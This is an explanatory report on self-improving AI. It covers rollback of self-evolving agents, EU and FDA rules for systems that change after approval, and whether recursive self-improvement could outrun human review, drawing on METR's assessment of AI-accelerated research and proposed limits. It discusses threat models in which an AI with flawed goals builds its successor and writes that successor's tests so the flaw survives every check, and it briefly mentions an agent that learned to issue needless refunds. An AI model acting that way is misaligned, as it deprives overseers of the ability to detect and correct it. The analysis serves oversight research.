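When a safeguard reveals a problem, people need an earlier version to return to. Exo can restore the harness code, the agent's stored data and its working environment separately, so a developer can remove a faulty tool without losing the files from the current project. A rollback leaves the protected history intact, including the record of what went wrong.

Deciding how far back to go can be difficult. Suppose an agent saves a bad note in round 55 and people discover it in round 80. Restoring the checkpoint from round 50 removes the note but also 30 rounds of useful lessons. Deleting only the note keeps those lessons, including any that the agent based on the mistake. A lesson stored in the model's weights usually can't be deleted on its own, so the developer has to restore a whole checkpoint and repeat the later training without the harmful material. Restoring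 an earlier version also can't recover money the agent has refunded or recall a private message it has sent.

People first have to work out which update caused the problem. Das and colleagues could attribute failures to self-evolution as a whole, but they say that tracing a failure to a particular note or tool would require comparing the agent with one that differed only in that item. Developers can make this comparison if they have kept every version and a record of each run, but they often don't publish these records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or run records, which are needed to reproduce a result. The developers may have kept records that they didn't publish.

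### Approval in advance under EU and US rules

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem with products that change after approval. The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets those requirements. If the system is later substantially modified, it legally counts as a new system and must be assessed again.

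A system that keeps learning could never stay approved if every change it learned counted as a substantial modification, so Recital 128 of the EU AI Act (2024) excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and the original assessment covered. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. Providers must also keep monitoring these systems after they go on sale, which Recital 155 describes as a key way to address risks from continued learning.

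These requirements don't yet apply to high-risk systems. A regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The agreed changes postpone the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). When CERRE published this in June, the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

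The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans for medical devices that contain AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a scan-reading program on new scans every three months and release each new version only if it detects at least 95% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans.

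The FDA's guidance is already in use. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) reported the first final version in December 2024. The current version dates from August 2025.

Advance approval works well for a program that retrains on more data of a known kind. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes its own tools, because nobody can list those tools beforehand. A provider could instead specify which parts of the agent may change and which tests each new version must pass, but the approval would then be only as good as those tests. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the changes in the original assessment. A broad definition avoids later reassessments but requires more evidence at the start.

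Even a change that follows an approved plan can impair another system that relies on the changed one. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An approved update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what a given risk score means. The alarm system may then work less well, although nobody has changed it and neither system has had a substantial modification.

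General-purpose assistants are even harder to fit into these rules, because most have never had a conformity assessment that could serve as a baseline. CERRE gives the example of an assistant that gains the ability to plan and use tools, then contributes to high-risk work that no one assigned to it. Under the Act, a company is responsible when it gives a system a new high-risk purpose, but it is unclear who is responsible when that purpose emerges from the system's own actions.

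## Whether self-improvement could outrun human oversight

Testing and approval protect people only if they can finish checking one version of a system before the next one replaces it. The most serious worry about self-improving AI is that one day they won't be able to. The worry builds on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes. As an argument for catastrophic risk, it has four steps:

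1. Training on its own experience makes an AI system more capable.
2. A more capable system makes further improvements faster.
3. New versions eventually arrive faster than people can check them.
4. A system with a flaw in its goals helps to build its successor, which inherits the flaw and is better able to act on it.

If all four steps hold, a flaw that did little harm in an early version could cause a catastrophe in a later one, when people might no longer be able to correct the flaw. Experiments support the claim that self-training raises ability, although the gains seem to run out quickly in closed loops. Most of the disagreement is about whether greater ability speeds up further improvement enough for the process to run away.

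### How the gains add up

Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later round adds k times as much as the one before. After n rounds the total gain is

10(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If k is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − k), which is 20 for k = 0.5 and 100 for k = 0.9. If k is exactly 1, every round adds another 10, so the total has no limit but progress never speeds up. If k is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

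Early results are weak evidence of which case applies. After three rounds, the total is 27.1 for k = 0.9 and 33.1 for k = 1.1, and noise in a benchmark could hide that difference. After 50 rounds, the total is about 99 for k = 0.9 and more than 11,000 for k = 1.1.

Self-training experiments give rough values of k. It was about 0.16 for R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model, based on its mathematics scores over the first three rounds, and about 0.27 for Gemma 3 4B on the knights-and-knaves puzzles. These values are far below 1, but the experiments could hardly have produced a runaway. Scores can't rise above 100%, and the training procedure stayed fixed, so the improvement wasn't recursive.

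Three things largely determine k in a system that improves its own training. The first is the quality of its feedback, which declines as problems get harder if it comes from a majority vote, but not if it comes from a proof checker. The second is how long an experiment takes. If testing an idea requires a month of training, a researcher who thinks ten times faster still waits a month for the result. The third is compute, which limits how many ideas a laboratory can test at once.

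The length of each round matters for oversight as much as k does. Suppose k is 0.9, the first round takes 12 months, each later round takes half as long as the last, and a thorough safety review takes one month. The fifth round takes about three weeks, so from then on each new version is ready before reviewers finish with the previous one. By the end of the fourth round, the system has made only about 34% of the progress it will ever make, so improvement can outrun oversight even if it has a ceiling.

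### Agents in a laboratory

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers very different activities. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some AI companies use it whenever AI gives any feedback on how to improve a model, while others use it only when AI does the work fully autonomously. A model that trains on its own votes differs from a company whose AI agents write code and run experiments, because people at the company still choose the goals, pay for the computers and test the results against outside standards.

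In *AutoRL*, a system built by Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan, AI agents divide the work of supervising another model's reinforcement learning. Four agents watch for problems such as a sudden drop in reward, three propose and criticise remedies, and one decides whether to apply them. During a 14.7-day run on coding tasks, the system recovered from 11 failures without human help, and the trained model's success rate on software engineering tasks rose from 52.3% to 65.1%. That rise includes the effect of the training itself, but on Qwen3-4B, AutoRL also did better than a fixed training recipe on all nine benchmarks.

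The agents mostly proposed small changes. In one run they proposed 131, and the system applied 20, all of them refinements of the existing recipe. Three of the proposals would have redesigned the learning rule, but none of those three was used. People kept control of the objectives, the budget and access to new data, and the agents couldn't change the final evaluation.

According to ABC News, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That same month, OpenAI announced a "research intern", an AI system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

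Because a laboratory brings in new data and real test results, its k could be much higher than R-Zero's. People also have more chances to notice a problem and stop the work, as long as they keep using those chances.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, computing resources and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate.

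METR measured the improvement in Anthropic's models mainly with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

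METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These two conclusions matter most for estimating k, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

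A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

The other measurement is code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher produces. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

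Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One doubling of the pace is weak support for that, because it shows only that AI helps. The value of k depends on whether the next model improvement produces a similar speed-up, and nobody has had time to observe that yet.

### How much faster researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' output. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor m such that

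s·m + (1 − s) = 2, which gives m = (1 + s)/s

This is 2.5 if algorithms contributed two-thirds of earlier progress and 3 if they contributed half, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and experiment compute C matter equally, so that

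algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.5 × C^0.5

If C stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need more labour to keep up the same pace, so Cotra roughly estimates that the present requirement is ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that C, the compute used for experiments, probably didn't stay the same. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but this objection concerns experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Tripling algorithmic progress with fixed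 compute would take about 7.4 times as much labour, but if experiment compute also tripled, three times as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

If AI labour alone drives the acceleration, it could continue on the computers a company already owns. But if each speed-up also needs more compute for experiments, people can slow the process by limiting that compute, the kind of regulation Tadepalli favours.

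Limits on the size of a single training run would work less well. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models were the most capable available.

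Without more hardware, a company may also make less algorithmic progress than past rates suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A laboratory limited to the small run would get only the 1.1-fold gain. Davidson expects this to weaken the argument for runaway self-improvement only slightly, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of their training runs doesn't change much in that time.

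### Why the gains might not compound

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential. In the simple model, that means a k of about 1 with rounds of constant length. Lambert's main reason is that AI agents are good at improving one number at a time, such as the score on a single test, but building a leading model requires many changes that work together. Late in training, most of the effort goes into gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging other abilities. Lambert also expects that adding more agents to a problem will produce more and more repetition.

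AutoRL's long list of small adjustments fits this account. METR's estimate, published eight months after Lambert's essay, fits it less well, because the rate of linear progress wouldn't double. But the estimate covers a single year and mostly tasks with clear answers, so the friction Lambert describes could still appear later or in work the benchmarks don't measure.

Salvaggio makes the stronger claim that a fully enclosed loop degenerates into noise, like the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. This fairly describes some closed loops, such as the solver that learned to answer 0 to everything. It applies less to a laboratory, which keeps bringing in new data and outside tests.

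Salvaggio's better evidence against automated research is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished conference papers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment but failed at the research itself. They made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. This is direct evidence that the agents lacked the judgement to run a research programme alone, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up for people who supply that judgement.

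### Whether checking can speed up too

People could keep pace with faster research if AI also made safety checks faster. So far, AI seems to help more with research than with checking. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

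A difference like this creates pressure to check less. Suppose a new model takes ten weeks to build and two weeks to check, so a company that skipped the checks would save a sixth of the time. If AI makes the building ten times faster and the checking no faster, each model takes three weeks, and skipping the checks would save two-thirds of the time.

Outside assessments face the same problem. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks. The models were improving at twice their earlier rate, so in that time they improved as much as they once did in about five months.

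The claim that successors inherit flawed goals has the least direct support. Self-evolving agents do pick up bad habits and pass them to later versions of themselves, as happened with the agent that learned to give needless refunds. A research agent could pass on a flaw through the training data it writes or the tests it designs. To cause a catastrophe, the flaw would also have to survive every check. If each version's tests had an independent 50% chance of catching it, it would survive five versions only about 3% of the time. But if developers run the same tests each time, a flaw that those tests can't detect would survive all five versions. The danger is therefore greatest when one AI system both builds its successor and writes the tests for it.

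Current models seem to be some way from that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July 2026 was low. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR also noted in May that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of the research itself.

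### Where to draw a line

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, a model crosses the threshold if overall progress is at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR also considers it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Tadepalli's objection applies to the second condition, because a company could attribute part of the acceleration to extra compute.

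This threshold would not cover a small closed-loop system. A university group could run R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter model for months without affecting any company's rate of progress.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies would commit not to train a model below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The limit would also give companies an incentive to get more out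 of reinforcement learning.

A loss limit would miss nearly every self-training method in the literature because these methods start from a model that has finished pretraining. Its recorded loss stays the same however much the model changes afterwards.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total compute that companies use to improve AI. Its definition is broad so that a company can't escape the limit by renaming its work, but the paper treats activities that use little compute as negligible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own output would therefore take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one four-millionth of 10²⁶.

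The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, bases its approach on how a system works. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A rule based on how a system works could cover even a small system that rewrites its own training procedure without review. It would be harder to enforce than a rule based on compute, because an inspector can estimate a data centre's compute from outside but has to see the software to know who approves each update. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.

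Disclosure could make any of these lines easier to apply. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. These measures, too, apply only to large developers.

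A limit on the pace of AI research can reasonably leave out small closed loops as long as they behave like R-Zero, whose gains ran out after three rounds. The resulting models should still go through ordinary safety tests before anyone uses them, because of their lost refusals and bad habits, which the limit would do little to address. Leaving these loops out would matter if someone found a self-training method whose gains didn't fade. Such a method could first appear in an experiment too small to be covered by a limit on compute or company-wide progress, and a large developer could then adopt it.
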